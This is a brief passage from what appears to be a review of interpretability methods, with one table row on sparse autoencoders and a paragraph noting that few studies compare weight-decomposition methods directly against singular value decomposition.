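| Sparse autoencoders | No | Large text sample | High: trains a second network | Approximates activations, not weights | GPT-4, one layer |

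Only Yan and colleagues compare their parts directly with singular directions, and only in one MLP output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues use transcoders as their baseline, and Lee and colleagues use random spaces. None of these studies tests an alternative against SVD on the same attention head and task.
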